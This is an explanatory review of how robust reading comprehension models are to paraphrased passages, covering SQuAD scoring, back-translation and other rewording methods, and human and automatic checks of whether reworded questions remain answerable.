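# How well reading comprehension models cope when the passage is paraphrased

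## What a reading comprehension test measures, and what rewording the passage adds

Machine reading comprehension is the task of answering questions about a given passage. Researchers have tested language systems this way since at least 1999, when one group compiled 600 reading questions like those given to American children in third to sixth grade. The test is appealing because a system that answers correctly seems to have understood what it read.

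A system can score well on a reading comprehension test without understanding the passage. The words of the question often appear in the passage close to the answer, so the system can find that spot and pick out a name or a date. Rewording the passage without changing its meaning can test for this, because a reader who understood the original should give the same answer to the new version, while a system that relied on particular words may not.

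### SQuAD 1.1 and its two scores

The best-known test of this kind is the Stanford Question Answering Dataset, or SQuAD. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) built it from 23,215 paragraphs in 536 Wikipedia articles, paying crowdworkers to write up to five questions on each paragraph. The workers highlighted each answer in the paragraph, so every answer is a span, an unbroken run of words from the passage. For example, in a paragraph where precipitation "falls under gravity", one question is what causes precipitation to fall, and the answer is "gravity". The version in general use, SQuAD 1.1, has 87,599 questions for training, 10,570 for development and 9,533 for the final test.

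Spans are easy to grade by machine, but two sensible readers will often highlight slightly different stretches of text. The Stanford team therefore collected at least two more answers from other workers for each development and test question, giving each at least three reference answers. For instance, a passage on SQuAD's *Harvard University* page describes a library "with over 18 million volumes", and a question asks how many volumes it contains. The three reference answers are "18 million volumes", "18 million" and "over 18 million".

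Exact match (EM) is the share of a model's answers that are identical to at least one of the reference answers. Before comparing answers, the official scoring script (there is a copy on the model-sharing site Hugging Face) converts them to lower case and removes punctuation, extra spaces and the words "a", "an" and "the".

F1 gives partial credit for overlapping words. It combines precision P, the share of the model's words that are also in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's words that are also in the model's answer:

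F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

Suppose a model highlights "over 18 million volumes". Three of its four words match the reference answer "18 million volumes", so P is 3/4, and it includes all three reference words, so R is 1. F1 is therefore 1.5/1.75, or 0.857. The reference "over 18 million" gives the same figure, and the shorter "18 million" gives 0.667. The script keeps the best of the three, so the answer scores 85.7% on F1, but it scores zero on exact match even though a teacher would accept it. The F1 for the whole dataset is the average of these best scores over all questions. When the reference and the model's answer are each just a year and the years differ, no words overlap, so both scores are zero.

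This strictness about answer boundaries explains why people score well below 100. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) gives human scores on SQuAD 1.1 of 82.3 EM and 91.2 F1, based on grading one person's answers against the other references. (The lower scores in the 2016 paper, 77.0 and 86.8, are for version 1.0.) Most of the human "errors" in version 1.0 were differences like "monsoon trough" versus "movement of the monsoon trough". An EM of 82.3 does not mean that people misunderstood the passage 18% of the time.

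Models passed the human EM in January 2018. Feldman (2018), in *AI Software Outperforms Humans on Reading Comprehension Test*, reported EM scores of 82.44 for a system from Alibaba and 82.65 for one from Microsoft. Models passed the human F1 in September of that year, according to the AI Index (2021), an annual survey of the field from Stanford University, and by 2020 the best model had reached an F1 of 95.38. All of these scores are for passages in their original Wikipedia wording.

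### What counts as rewording the passage

SQuAD already contains a good deal of paraphrase between question and passage. Workers were told to avoid the passage's own phrases, and the collection website disabled copying and pasting. Rajpurkar and colleagues examined 192 development questions by hand and found that every one differed from the passage in vocabulary or grammar. A third used synonyms for the passage's wording ("called" in the question, "referred to" in the passage), and 64% differed in sentence structure. People did equally well however far the two structures diverged, while the researchers' statistical model got worse as the divergence grew. The researchers suggested that the size of such a decline could show whether a model was generalising in the right way.

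In that comparison, the questions whose structure diverges most from the passage may also be harder for other reasons. Rewording the passage allows a cleaner comparison, because the same question can be asked about both the original and the reworded version.

Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2023) studied this most directly in *Are Machine Reading Comprehension Systems Robust to Context Paraphrasing?* ("context" is the field's usual word for the passage). They define a paraphrased passage as one that conveys the same meaning in different wording, so the question and its reference answers can stay the same. They reworded every sentence of the passage by using software to translate it into another language and back. Because the answer has to be a span of the passage, the exact words of the reference answers must also survive the translation, and they dropped questions for which this failed.

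Several similar tests measure something else. One rewords only the question ("When did Joseph Willard, president of Harvard, die?"), so the model still searches the original passage. Rewording the passage changes all the text the model searches, including sentences unrelated to the answer.

Other experiments reword only a chosen part of the passage. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) rewords only the sentence that contains the answer, using machine translation. Beyoncé goes from being "rated as the most powerful female musician" to being "named as the most influential music girl". *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* (2020) describes a more targeted method, which alters the words of a passage one at a time to find the five that matter most to the model's prediction, then generates paraphrases without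 those five. On 1,000 SQuAD questions, this lowered a model's F1 from 89.96 to 84.55. Wu and colleagues object that variation in real text can fall anywhere in a passage, so a test that chooses where to reword doesn't imitate it. The objection seems reasonable, since a targeted paraphrase is a search for a weak point and its result is little evidence of how a model would do on an ordinary rewrite.

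A model that scores well on SQuAD may still be misled by a distracting sentence added to the passage, as Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang point out. Because the original wording stays the same, a model that fails this test has failed to ignore new, irrelevant material, which a paraphrase should not contain.

SQuAD 2.0, the successor dataset, is closer to the opposite test, because it checks whether a model detects a change in meaning. Crowdworkers wrote questions for it that look answerable but are not. One passage gives the sea-level projection from a "Third Assessment Report", and the question asks for the projection in the fourth, so the model should decline to answer. A true paraphrase, by contrast, should leave the model's answer unchanged. A model that ignored small changes of wording would do very well on paraphrases and badly on SQuAD 2.0, so consistency under rewording is useful only if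 the model also detects when the meaning has changed.

### The year Joseph Willard died

Wu and colleagues open their paper with an example from the Harvard article. The question is "In what year did Harvard President Joseph Willard die?" The passage reports that David Tappan, a professor of divinity, died in 1803, that Willard "died a year later, in 1804", and that a struggle then broke out over their replacements. All three reference answers are 1804. The model tested, RoBERTa-large, also answered 1804. It is an encoder model in the same family as Google's BERT, fine-tuned to mark the answer span in a passage.

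After the passage is translated into another language and back, Tappan still dies in 1803 and Willard still dies "a year later", but the date 1804 is now attached to the quarrel: "a battle broke out in 1804 for their successors". Given this text, RoBERTa-large answered 1803 and a person answered 1804.

The failure is striking, since the model gave the date of another man's death as Willard's. But the original states the year of Willard's death right after the verb, while the reworded passage never states it. A reader has to see that "a year later" counts from 1803 and add one, or guess that the fight over the succession began in the year the post fell vacant, which happens to give the right answer. The new text is therefore harder as well as different, and it makes a slightly different claim, because the original never quite says when the struggle began.

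So the example alone cannot show whether the model failed because of the new wording or because of the extra step. A fairer test would use a paraphrase that still states the fact, such as "Harvard's president, Joseph Willard, followed him to the grave in 1804". If RoBERTa-large had answered 1803 to that version, the error would be due to the wording alone.

This is a general risk of the method, and Willard is a mild case because the answer is still recoverable. In *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (2020), which used multiple-choice questions and a different paraphrasing program, human judges found 15 of 50 sampled examples unanswerable after the rewording, 13 of them because key information was missing. The researchers left paraphrase out of their benchmark for that reason. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks* (2024) analyzes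 multiple-choice tests and concludes that the passage, along with the question, controls how complex an item is. Rewriting the passage is therefore likely to change the difficulty a little, and sometimes a lot, even when the meaning stays mostly the same.

### Points and percentages

A fall in score can be stated in two ways, and papers do not always make it obvious which one they are using. The point drop is the original score minus the score on the reworded passages, in percentage points. The relative drop divides that difference by the original score:

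relative drop = (original − reworded) / original

ALBERT, another encoder model, scored 92.64 F1 on the original passages of the 2023 study's final test set and 54.16 on the reworded ones, a drop of 38.5 points, or 41.5%. The study's headline finding, that every model's performance drops by more than 41%, is a relative figure. Reading it as 41 points would overstate ALBERT's drop by about three points, and the error would be larger for a model with a lower original score.

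The choice can even reverse a ranking, as happens when ALBERT is set beside DistilBERT, a much smaller model, on the same questions:

| Model and score | Original | Reworded | Point drop | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALBERT, F1 | 92.64 | 54.16 | 38.5 | 41.5% |
| DistilBERT, F1 | 73.50 | 39.05 | 34.5 | 46.9% |
| ALBERT, EM | 88.61 | 44.30 | 44.3 | 50.0% |

DistilBERT lost fewer points than ALBERT but a larger share of its original score. The drop in points is closer to what a user would notice, which is how many more answers in a hundred go wrong. The relative drop shows how much of a model's earlier success depended on the original wording, but it makes weak models look fragile, since a model that falls from 10 points to 5 has lost half its score. The choice of metric also matters. In the last row, ALBERT lost 41.5% of its F1 but half of its exact matches. A drop is therefore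 hard to interpret without its metric and starting score.

When the starting score is high and the drop is small, it makes little difference whether the drop is reported in points or as a percentage. RoBERTa-large's F1 fell from 94.24 to 92.02 when the passages were translated into French and back, a drop of 2.2 points or 2.4%.

### How well models cope, in brief

That French result is much more typical of ordinary rewording than ALBERT's collapse. Wu and colleagues tested RoBERTa-large on SQuAD passages reworded by translation through each of twelve languages, keeping every passage that still contained the reference answers. The model lost fewer than five F1 points for nine of the languages, including only 1.5 for Spanish. The largest loss was 19.2 points, for Hindi. These figures were calculated before anyone had checked whether the passages kept their meaning. Llama-2, a large language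 model that generates text, whereas RoBERTa marks a span in the passage, also did consistently worse on paraphrased passages in the multiple-choice tests of *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Analyze NLP Classification Tasks*.

The drops above 41% come from 158 questions that the 2023 study selected because RoBERTa-large had answered them correctly on the original passage and wrongly on the reworded one. Other models fail many of the same questions, which shows that they share weaknesses. Because the questions were selected this way, the drops don't show how often rewording a passage will make a model go wrong. The unselected passages are better evidence of that, and on most of them scores fall by a few points.

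## Ways to reword a passage and keep its questions

A reworded passage is useful for testing only if it means the same as the original and the scoring program can still recognise correct answers to the old questions. Scoring is harder than it may seem because SQuAD's program compares strings of words.

### Back-translation

Wu and colleagues used back-translation, which means translating a text into another language (the pivot language) and back. They translated the 2,067 passages in SQuAD 1.1's development set with OPUS-MT, a collection of neural translation models. They chose twelve pivot languages based on how many speakers each has and how well the models translate it. Eight are Indo-European (Spanish, French, Italian, German, Dutch, Swedish, Russian and Hindi), and the others are Chinese, Indonesian, Vietnamese and Finnish.

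The method takes little human effort. Twelve versions of 2,067 passages come to almost 25,000 paragraphs, which would be a lot for people to write. The whole passage changes, and because the translation software has no information about the question or the model under test, the changes can't be targeted at a weakness. The method changes grammar as well as vocabulary. For example, one sentence in a passage on steam engines originally begins with an invention and names "British engineer Arthur Woolf" later, while the reworded sentence begins with Woolf.

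The drawback is that translation software makes mistakes, and each passage goes through it twice. Some examples from the study:

| Original | After back-translation |
|---|---|
| "sideline reporter John Sutcliffe" | "side EPOR John Sutcliffe" |
| "overlies the East African Rift" | "survives the East African Rift" |
| "The game's media day" | "The video day of the game" |
| "Sudbury model democratic schools" | "Model schools in Sudbury" |

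"Side EPOR" is obviously broken English. The Sudbury phrase is more of a problem because it reads well but changes the meaning, since a school that follows the Sudbury model need not be in Sudbury. OPUS-MT translated each sentence alone, so it could not use the rest of the paragraph to resolve ambiguous phrases.

The choice of pivot language also matters, but its effect is hard to interpret. A language whose grammar is far from English might rearrange the sentences more, making the test harder. But translation models also vary in quality, and a poor one produces poor English. Either could explain RoBERTa-large's large drop in performance on passages translated through Hindi.

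### Requiring the answer to survive

Wu and colleagues kept a question only if all its reference answers survived the translation word for word, and they dropped any passage left without a question. They then reduced the original set to the same passages and questions, so the two test sets differ only in the wording of the passages. Each pivot language has its own selection, so the score drops for the twelve languages come from twelve different sets of questions.

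Without some rule like this, the scores would be misleading. If the paraphrase changed "gravity" to "the pull of the Earth", a model that selected the new phrase would score zero for a correct answer.

But the rule can drop a question even when the paraphrase is accurate. For example, one passage describes the Harvard library "with over 18 million volumes", and one of the three reference answers is "over 18 million". If a translation produced "more than 18 million volumes", the question would be dropped. The rule can also be too lax, because it requires only that the words occur somewhere in the passage. The Willard example passed because "1804" was still in the text, even though it had become the date of the quarrel.

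To make extra training examples, the researchers translated 2,694 training passages into Finnish and back. They kept 2,459 of the passages (91%) but only 8,075 of the 12,723 questions (63%). The losses are probably heavier for development questions, which have at least three reference answers that must all survive, while training questions have only one.

The surviving questions are somewhat easier than the full development set, even with the passages in their original wording. RoBERTa-large scores 93.1 F1 on the full set and between 93.98 (the Dutch selection) and 95.29 (the Hindi one) on the surviving questions. The two easiest selections are those for Hindi and Vietnamese, the two pivots that hurt the model most. This is probably because rough translation destroys most of the longer, descriptive answers and leaves names, dates and numbers. Questions with numeric answers seem to be easy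 for models. *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* reports that "when" and "how" questions were the easiest on SQuAD, however the researchers altered the passage.

A test built this way also leaves out questions whose answers, such as causes or purposes, were reworded. Rewording may well do the most harm on those questions, so the drops probably understate its effect on SQuAD as a whole. Mistranslation inflates the drops, though, and nobody has measured which bias is larger.

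### Rewriting one sentence at a time

One way to keep the questions is to leave the answer unchanged. *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks* does this with the Improved ParaBank Rewriter, a program that paraphrases single sentences using machine-translation methods. The researchers split the passage into sentences, ran the rewriter on each sentence that didn't contain the answer, and joined the results. The changes are modest. In a sentence about physics, for example, "connection" becomes "link", and "described by detailed treatment with" becomes "described in detail by".

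This method keeps every question, which removes the selection problem. But it leaves the sentence that matters most for answering in its original wording, so a model that finds answers by matching words between the question and that sentence can still do so. The researchers saw no large increase in errors and concluded that the paraphrases were not aggressive enough.

They then tried what they call strategic paraphrasing, the targeted method that forbids the five words that matter most to the model. A word counts as important if deleting it makes the model less confident in a correct answer or more confident in a wrong one. The paper computes confidence from two probability distributions over the words of the passage, one for where the answer starts (s) and one for where it ends (e):

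confidence = 1 − (H(s) + H(e)) / 2

Here H is the entropy of a distribution, scaled to run from 0 to 1. It is low when the model puts nearly all its probability on one word, so confidence is close to 1 when the model does this for both the first and last words of the answer.

Many of the forbidden words also appeared in the question, so the procedure removes the overlap between question and passage. This is useful for testing whether models depend on that overlap, but it can also remove the facts needed to answer the question. One question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?" In the original passage, Demaryius Thomas "led the team with 105 receptions for 1,304 yards". In the strategic paraphrase, he is a "veteran earman" who "was leading a team of 1,304 yards". The model switched its answer to Emmanuel Sanders, who caught 76 passes. A person might still guess Thomas, but the paraphrase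 no longer mentions the 105 receptions. This example also alters the sentence with the answer, which the ordinary version of the method avoids.

The forbidden words also depend on the model, so two models would get different rewrites of the same passage, and their scores would not be directly comparable.

*Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* uses the Syntactically Controlled Paraphrase Network (SCPN), which rewrites a sentence to fit a parse template. The template outlines the new sentence's grammatical structure, for example a noun phrase followed by a verb phrase. The researchers ran SCPN on passages from RACE, a multiple-choice dataset drawn from examinations. As the template, they used the top two levels of each sentence's own parse tree, so the broad structure stayed the same while the wording inside it changed. Other templates, such as the most common one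 in the test set, gave more grammatical variety but fewer usable passages.

In a multiple-choice test, the paraphrase doesn't have to keep the answer's exact wording, because the program only checks which option the model picks. But this check doesn't detect when the paraphrase loses the fact behind the answer, as often happened here. SCPN was originally used to attack systems that classify single sentences, for instance as positive or negative. A sentence can lose a detail and still be positive, but that detail may be the answer to a reading comprehension question.

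### Two human versions of the same text

People can also do the rewording, and two existing datasets make use of texts that people had already written twice.

Saha, Aralikatte and colleagues (2018), in *DuoRC*, collected 7,680 pairs of film plots, one from Wikipedia and one from IMDb. The two plots in a pair have different authors, and only 26% of the words that occur in either plot occur in both. The IMDb version is usually longer, at 926 words on average against 580.

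Crowdworkers read the shorter plot and wrote 85,773 questions with answers. Two to three weeks later, a mostly different group answered the same questions from the longer plot. They copied a span in 50% of cases, wrote an answer in their own words in 37% and marked the question as unanswerable in 13%. Because the second group supplied new answers, the original ones did not have to be correct for the longer plot.

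This changes the wording much more than any of the programs above do. For the film *Twelve Monkeys*, one question asks who gives the hero, Cole, a handgun, and in the longer plot a man called Jose hands him "a revolver". But the content differs too. Only 40.7% of the questions got the same answer from both plots, and for 37.8% the two answers had no words in common. Some of the differences are harmless, such as "using his wife's gun" and "with Dana's handgun", where Dana is the wife. Other differences are more serious. When asked what the character Railly confronts Cole with, workers using one plot answered "Evidence of his time travel", while those using the other answered that the "Army of 12 Monkeys" poses a threat. If a model does worse on the longer plots, the reason could be the wording, the extra length or a missing fact.

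OneStopQA's reworded passages stay much closer to the original content. For *STARC*, Berzak, Malmaud and Levy (2020) built the dataset from 30 *Guardian* articles on a website for English learners. Each article has an advanced version, which is the newspaper's own text, and intermediate and elementary versions, which professional editors simplified from it. The researchers wrote three questions for each of the 162 paragraphs, 486 in total, and made sure all three versions of a paragraph contain the answers.

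The questions are multiple-choice, and the correct option usually avoids the passage's wording. For example, in a paragraph about Bolivia, the advanced version calls the 1961 convention on drugs "the framework that governs international drugs policy", and the elementary version calls it "the agreement that controls international drugs policy". The correct answer to a question about the convention's purpose is "Regulating international policy on drugs", which uses neither version's verb.

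Each question in the dataset has three wrong options. One is a plausible misreading of the part of the text that holds the answer, another draws on a different part, and the third has no support in the passage. This could make the dataset useful for studying rewording, because a model that switches from the correct option to the plausible misreading when the passage is reworded has probably still found the right part of the text.

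Of all the designs here, this one does the most to preserve the meaning while a person rewrites the whole text. Its weakness is that the rewriting always simplifies. The average paragraph shrinks from 139 words at the advanced level to 112 at the elementary level, and the average sentence from 26 to 21. The editors also cut material and occasionally changed its order. Unfamiliar wording might lower a model's score while the shorter, plainer text raises it, so the two effects could cancel out.

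### Edits from Wikipedia's history

SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, where people keep rewriting them. Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025), in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, used these edits as a source of natural rewording. They downloaded each article's full revision history and compared each revision with the one before it. When a paragraph had changed, they kept the earlier and later versions as a pair if both were longer than 500 characters. They then looked for pairs whose earlier version matched a SQuAD passage, choosing one at random if there were several, and applied the same survival rule as in their back-translation study.

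People wrote these changes, and a deployed system could encounter them. The method works only for datasets built on Wikipedia, but there are many of those, and the researchers applied it to nine.

Most editors aren't trying to paraphrase, however. The researchers sorted a sample of the edits by purpose and found that copy editing and elaboration were the most common. Other categories included simplification, fact updates and vandalism. Copy editing often produces a paraphrase. In a passage about money problems in construction projects, for example, one edit changed "even when the overall total is enough" to "even when the overall budget is adequate".

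Elaboration adds facts to a passage. One SQuAD passage lists University of Chicago alumni who went into business, including Jon Corzine, a former chief executive of Goldman Sachs. The edited version keeps the wording about Corzine but adds nine names, including Jon Winkelreid, a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO attended the university, the large language models GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-3-8B changed their answer from Corzine to Winkelreid. This is a real error, but it shows that new material distracted the models and doesn't show how they handle a paraphrase.

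The survival rule gives some protection against edits that change a fact, because a new figure usually replaces the old answer and the question is dropped. It doesn't protect against additions like the Goldman Sachs one. Many edits also leave the sentence with the answer unchanged, so the model faces hardly any rewording in the part of the passage it needs to answer the question.

### Prompting a language model

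The newest option is to ask a large language model for a paraphrase. It matters a great deal whether the prompt includes the question.

In *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*, Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude a question together with the passage that human annotators had marked as supporting the answer, and asked them to paraphrase the passage. They wanted to find out whether a rewritten passage could be more helpful than the best one in Wikipedia, not to test robustness.

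When the language models could see the question, they did much more than change the wording. They left out material irrelevant to the question and joined facts that the source kept apart. For example, one passage states that a military unit's logo is a banshee, and another that a banshee heralds a death in the family. The paraphrase combined these facts, which was most of the reasoning needed to answer the question. The models sometimes added their own inferences too. One source reports that Bruce Lee dropped out of college in early 1964, and the paraphrase adds that he "probably did not attend" the graduation ceremony that year, which is what the question asked.

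Models mostly scored higher on such passages, but this report does not count the passages as paraphrases, because the rewording has already done part of the work of answering the questions.

Leaving the question out of the prompt would remove this problem, since the language model could no longer fit its paraphrase to the answer. But some answer strings might then be lost, and dropping the questions that depend on them brings back the bias towards easy questions. Listing the answers in the prompt as phrases to keep would save those questions, but it would also reveal which facts matter, and the model might paraphrase those sentences more faithfully than the rest. Either way, someone would need to check the result, because a changed fact can be harder to notice in a fluent rewrite than in a clumsy translation.

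### The methods side by side

| Method | What changes | Is the answer string protected? | How the wording shifts | What may go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Every sentence | No, but a filter removes questions that lost theirs | Vocabulary and grammar, to a degree that depends on the pivot | Mistranslation; easier questions survive |
| ParaBank, ordinary | Sentences without the answer | Yes | Synonyms and small changes of structure | The key sentence keeps its old wording |
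| ParaBank, strategic | Wording around the five most important words | Not reliably: the published example rewrites the answer sentence | Away from the question's words | Key facts vanish; each model gets its own text |
| SCPN | Every sentence | Not needed (multiple choice) | New words within a set grammatical outline | Key facts vanish |
| DuoRC | The whole text | Not needed (workers give new answers) | Different author, length and level of detail | The two plots differ in content |
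| OneStopQA | Potentially the whole text | Not needed (multiple choice) | Towards shorter and simpler | Difficulty changes along with wording |
| Wikipedia revisions | Whatever the editor touched | No, but the same filter applies | From a few words to a reordered paragraph | New facts, distracting additions, vandalism |
| Language model given the question | The whole passage | No | Towards the question | The rewrite does part of the answering |
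| Language model not given the question | The whole passage | Only if the prompt or a filter sees to it | Depends on the prompt | Changed facts that are hard to spot |

Researchers have called most of these methods "paraphrase". *perturber* (2026), which presents a shared software library of 68 meaning-preserving text changes, points out a similar problem with typing errors. Each study programs its own, so two results labeled "typos" may not involve the same edit. The differences are larger with paraphrase, because one method may replace a few words with synonyms while another uses a different author's text.

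## Checking that people can still answer

A model's score can fall on paraphrased passages because the model handles the new wording poorly, or because the paraphrase removed the answer and nobody could get the question right. Researchers can't tell which happened from the score alone, so they need to check whether people can still answer the questions before attributing a drop to the model.

Unanswerable questions could account for the whole drop in accuracy on the multiple-choice passages reworded with SCPN. *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* reports that RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell from 83.7% to 72.3% on these passages. The human judges found 15 of the 50 questions in their sample unanswerable. If the model guessed among the four options on that 30% of questions and did as well as before on the rest, it would score 66.1% overall, which is lower than its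 actual score.

The real model probably did better because the options contain clues. A RoBERTa model that sees only the options scores 39.8%. Replacing the 25% with that figure gives 70.5% overall, close to the real score. The 30% is a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of only 50, but the broken questions alone could account for the whole drop.

A fair test needs valid examples, which are reworded passages and questions that a person can still answer correctly but that the model actually gets wrong.

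### The 2023 study's check

For each of their twelve back-translated test sets, Wu and colleagues took the questions RoBERTa-large answered correctly on the original passage but wrongly on the reworded one. They randomly sampled 10% of these questions from each set, 247 in all, so there must have been about 2,470 in total.

Two annotators then answered each question from the reworded passage, without seeing the original passage or the model's answer. Their instructions were to select the shortest run of words that answered the question, or to leave a blank if the question was completely unanswerable. The study used three annotators in total, including its first author.

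Exact match would have been too strict, so the researchers reviewed by hand every answer that differed from the references. For example, one question asks what can cause fluctuations in corn production, and the reworded passage says that "severe weather-related fluctuations" affect maize. One annotator answered "severe weather" and the other "severe weather-related". Neither exactly matches a reference answer ("weather-related fluctuations", "weather-related" or "weather"), but the researchers accepted both.

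When the two annotators' results differed, the third annotator decided between them. By this standard, people could answer 66 of the 247 questions (27%).

The researchers then found that 13 of the model's answers to those 66 questions were reasonable. Asked where Kenya is located, RoBERTa-large answered "on the equator", which is true and in the passage, but the reference answers are "Africa" and "in Africa". Removing these 13 left 53 valid examples, or 21% of the sample.

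Only about 21% of the model's apparent failures were valid evidence against it. Allowing for sampling error, the true share is somewhere between about 16% and 27%. This figure is an average over all twelve pivot languages, and it probably gives most weight to those that produce bad translations. The model's performance fell far more with Hindi than with Spanish, so Hindi probably supplied more of the failures, including many with broken passages. The share of valid examples was highest for Finnish. For the better pivot languages, more than 21% of the failures may be valid.

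The check also lacks a comparison with the original passages, since Wu and colleagues' annotators saw only the reworded ones. People might sometimes get some of the 181 failed questions wrong even with the original passage, so translation may not have caused every failure. *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023), a study of deliberately altered texts, compares people's accuracy on the original and altered versions. If they do significantly worse on the altered texts, many of those texts are invalid.

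### How far the annotators agreed

The two annotators often reached different results. The study measures their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of examples on which the annotators agree, and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each annotator gives each verdict. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Wu and colleagues report a kappa of about 0.48, which they describe as moderate disagreement.

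Suppose each annotator answered 30% of the questions correctly. By chance, both would succeed on 9% of the questions and both would fail on 49%, so pₑ is 0.58. A kappa of 0.48 then means that they agreed on about 78% of the examples, leaving about 54 of the 247 for the third annotator. The paper doesn't give the actual rates, so 54 is only a rough guess. But it is close to 66, the number of questions that passed, so a stricter or more lenient third annotator could have noticeably changed how many passed.

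The researchers acknowledge that some of their examples are debatable, and they call for a clearer definition of when a person can answer a question about an altered text. In one example, the question is who the "sideline commentator" for the broadcaster ESPN Deportes was at Super Bowl 50. The reworded passage names two members of the commentary crew and then "side EPOR John Sutcliffe". Both annotators considered the question unanswerable. A reader willing to guess might well have given the correct answer, Sutcliffe, but the instructions told annotators to answer only if they "truly" thought the passage supported an answer.

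### Automatic filters

Checking all 2,470 or so failures by hand would have taken ten times as much work, so Wu and colleagues tried to automate the check with filters. They judged each filter by its precision, the share of accepted examples that the annotators had found valid. Since 21% of the sample was valid, accepting examples at random would give a precision of about 0.21.

They first trained several classifiers on 129 features of the passages, such as lexical density and the overlap between neighbouring sentences. The best was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and it used 40 of the features. Its precision was 0.39, so about six in ten of the examples it accepted were invalid. This isn't very surprising, because such features describe the passage as a whole, while validity depends on whether the paraphrase kept one particular fact.

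They then tried GPT-3.5-turbo. The prompt contained the reworded passage, the question, the reference answers and RoBERTa-large's answer. It asked for a 1 if RoBERTa's answer was wrong but the passage still supported a correct one, and a 0 otherwise. Several versions of the prompt gave these results:

| Filter | Precision |
|---|---|
| Accepting at random | 0.21 |
| Random forest | 0.39 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo, plain instructions | 0.41 |
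| With three solved examples | 0.26 |
| With a request to think step by step | 0.23 |
| With both | 0.28 |

The additions that often help language models made this model perform worse. The researchers read some of its responses and found reasoning that contradicted the final verdict or was unrelated to the task.

They also had GPT-3.5-turbo answer the questions itself, with the option of "I do not know", and treated a question as answerable if the model succeeded. The precision was again 0.41, but this was measured against the 66 questions people could answer. Chance alone would give 0.27, so the result is a little less impressive than the earlier 0.41. The model's successes and failures didn't match those of people. It named John Sutcliffe in reply to a question that both annotators had given up on. On the passage about "Model schools in Sudbury", it answered "I do not know" when asked where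 besides schools popularly based authority is effective, though both annotators found the answer, "governments".

The precision of the plain prompt also varied between pivot languages. It was 1.0 for Finnish, 0.8 for Spanish, 0.67 for Vietnamese, and 0.5 for Italian and Swedish. It was 0.33 or less for the other seven languages, including zero for Hindi, Indonesian and French. Wu and colleagues kept only the five best languages, which raised the overall precision to 0.69.

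That figure is probably optimistic, because the researchers calculated it from the same annotated examples they used to choose the languages. Some languages will have done well partly by luck, which made them more likely to be chosen. Each language's result must also rest on few examples, since the sample averages about 21 per language and the filter accepted only some of them. Spanish probably had fewer than average because it caused so few failures. A new set of annotated examples from the five languages would have given a fairer estimate.

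The filter accepted 182 of the failures from these languages. The researchers then kept one reworded version of each passage, which left 158 questions on 150 passages. The study's headline drops of more than 41% come from these questions. About 109 of them are valid if the precision of 0.69 holds, but only about 65 are if the true precision is nearer the 0.41 found across all languages. Wu and colleagues say that the set contains noise and leave removing it to future work.

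### The media day that became a video day

One item from the final set shows how hard it can be to judge whether a question is fair. According to a passage on Super Bowl 50, the game's media day, typically held on the Tuesday afternoon before the game, moved to Monday evening and was renamed "Super Bowl Opening Night". In the back-translated version, "the video day of the game" usually takes place on Tuesday afternoon "before playing games", and it "was moved to Monday night and was reset as Super Bowl Opening Night". When asked "What day of the week was Media Day held on for Super Bowl 50?", the model answered Monday on the original passage and Tuesday on the reworded one.

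There is a good case for counting this as an error. Both versions make clear that the event moved from Tuesday to Monday. The sentence describes only one event, so even a reader who knows nothing about American football would probably take the "video day" to be the Media Day in the question, and should then answer Monday.

But "media day" is the usual name of the event, and "video day" doesn't mean the same thing. A human editor might have written "press day" or kept the original name. A cautious reader could wonder whether the video day was a separate occasion, perhaps for filming the players, and leave the question blank.

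The item seems valid, since most people would get it right and Tuesday is clearly wrong. But it is a poor test of paraphrase, because the reader has to work out what a mistranslation was meant to say before answering. A model may fail it because the text is garbled and still cope well with a competent rewrite.

People could also still answer the question about governments after the Sudbury passage was mistranslated, because the answer doesn't depend on which schools the passage describes. Checking that people can answer removes the questions that rewording has made unanswerable, but it doesn't show that the passage still means the same thing.

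### Validity rates for other rewording methods

Researchers have checked other rewording methods too, but they sampled different things and asked people different questions:

| Method | What the researchers sampled | What people judged | Share that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | 247 failures of RoBERTa-large | Could they answer? | 27%, or 21% after removing acceptable model answers |
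| SCPN | 50 reworded questions, whether or not a model failed | Could they answer? | 70% |
| ParaBank, ordinary | 100 reworded passages, whether or not a model failed | Was the meaning the same? | 83% |
| Wikipedia revisions | 210 edited passages on which at least one of 16 encoder models failed | Could they answer? | 86% |

A paraphrasing method looks much worse when people check only the questions a model got wrong than when they check a sample of all the questions. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions correctly on the original passages, and rewording the passages makes 50 of the questions unanswerable. The model misses 45 of those 50 and 15 of the other 950. People could still answer 95% of all the questions, but only 25% (15 of 60) of the ones the model missed. So the 27% for back-translation is possible even if most back-translated passages are usable.

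SCPN's 70% is poor, because that sample included questions the models got right. Because of this result, the researchers left paraphrase out of their benchmark, AdvRACE. The judges were professional annotators who could mark a question as unanswerable but then had to give a reason, such as missing information, conflicting information or more than one correct option.

The 83% for ParaBank comes from *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*. It is better than the 65% that the same study found after replacing a random quarter of the words with words that a standard measure treats as similar, such as "microscopic" with "insects" and "forces" with "troops". People could probably answer more than 83% of the ParaBank questions, because the paraphrasing program didn't change the sentence containing the answer, and a changed detail elsewhere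 in the passage often doesn't affect the answer.

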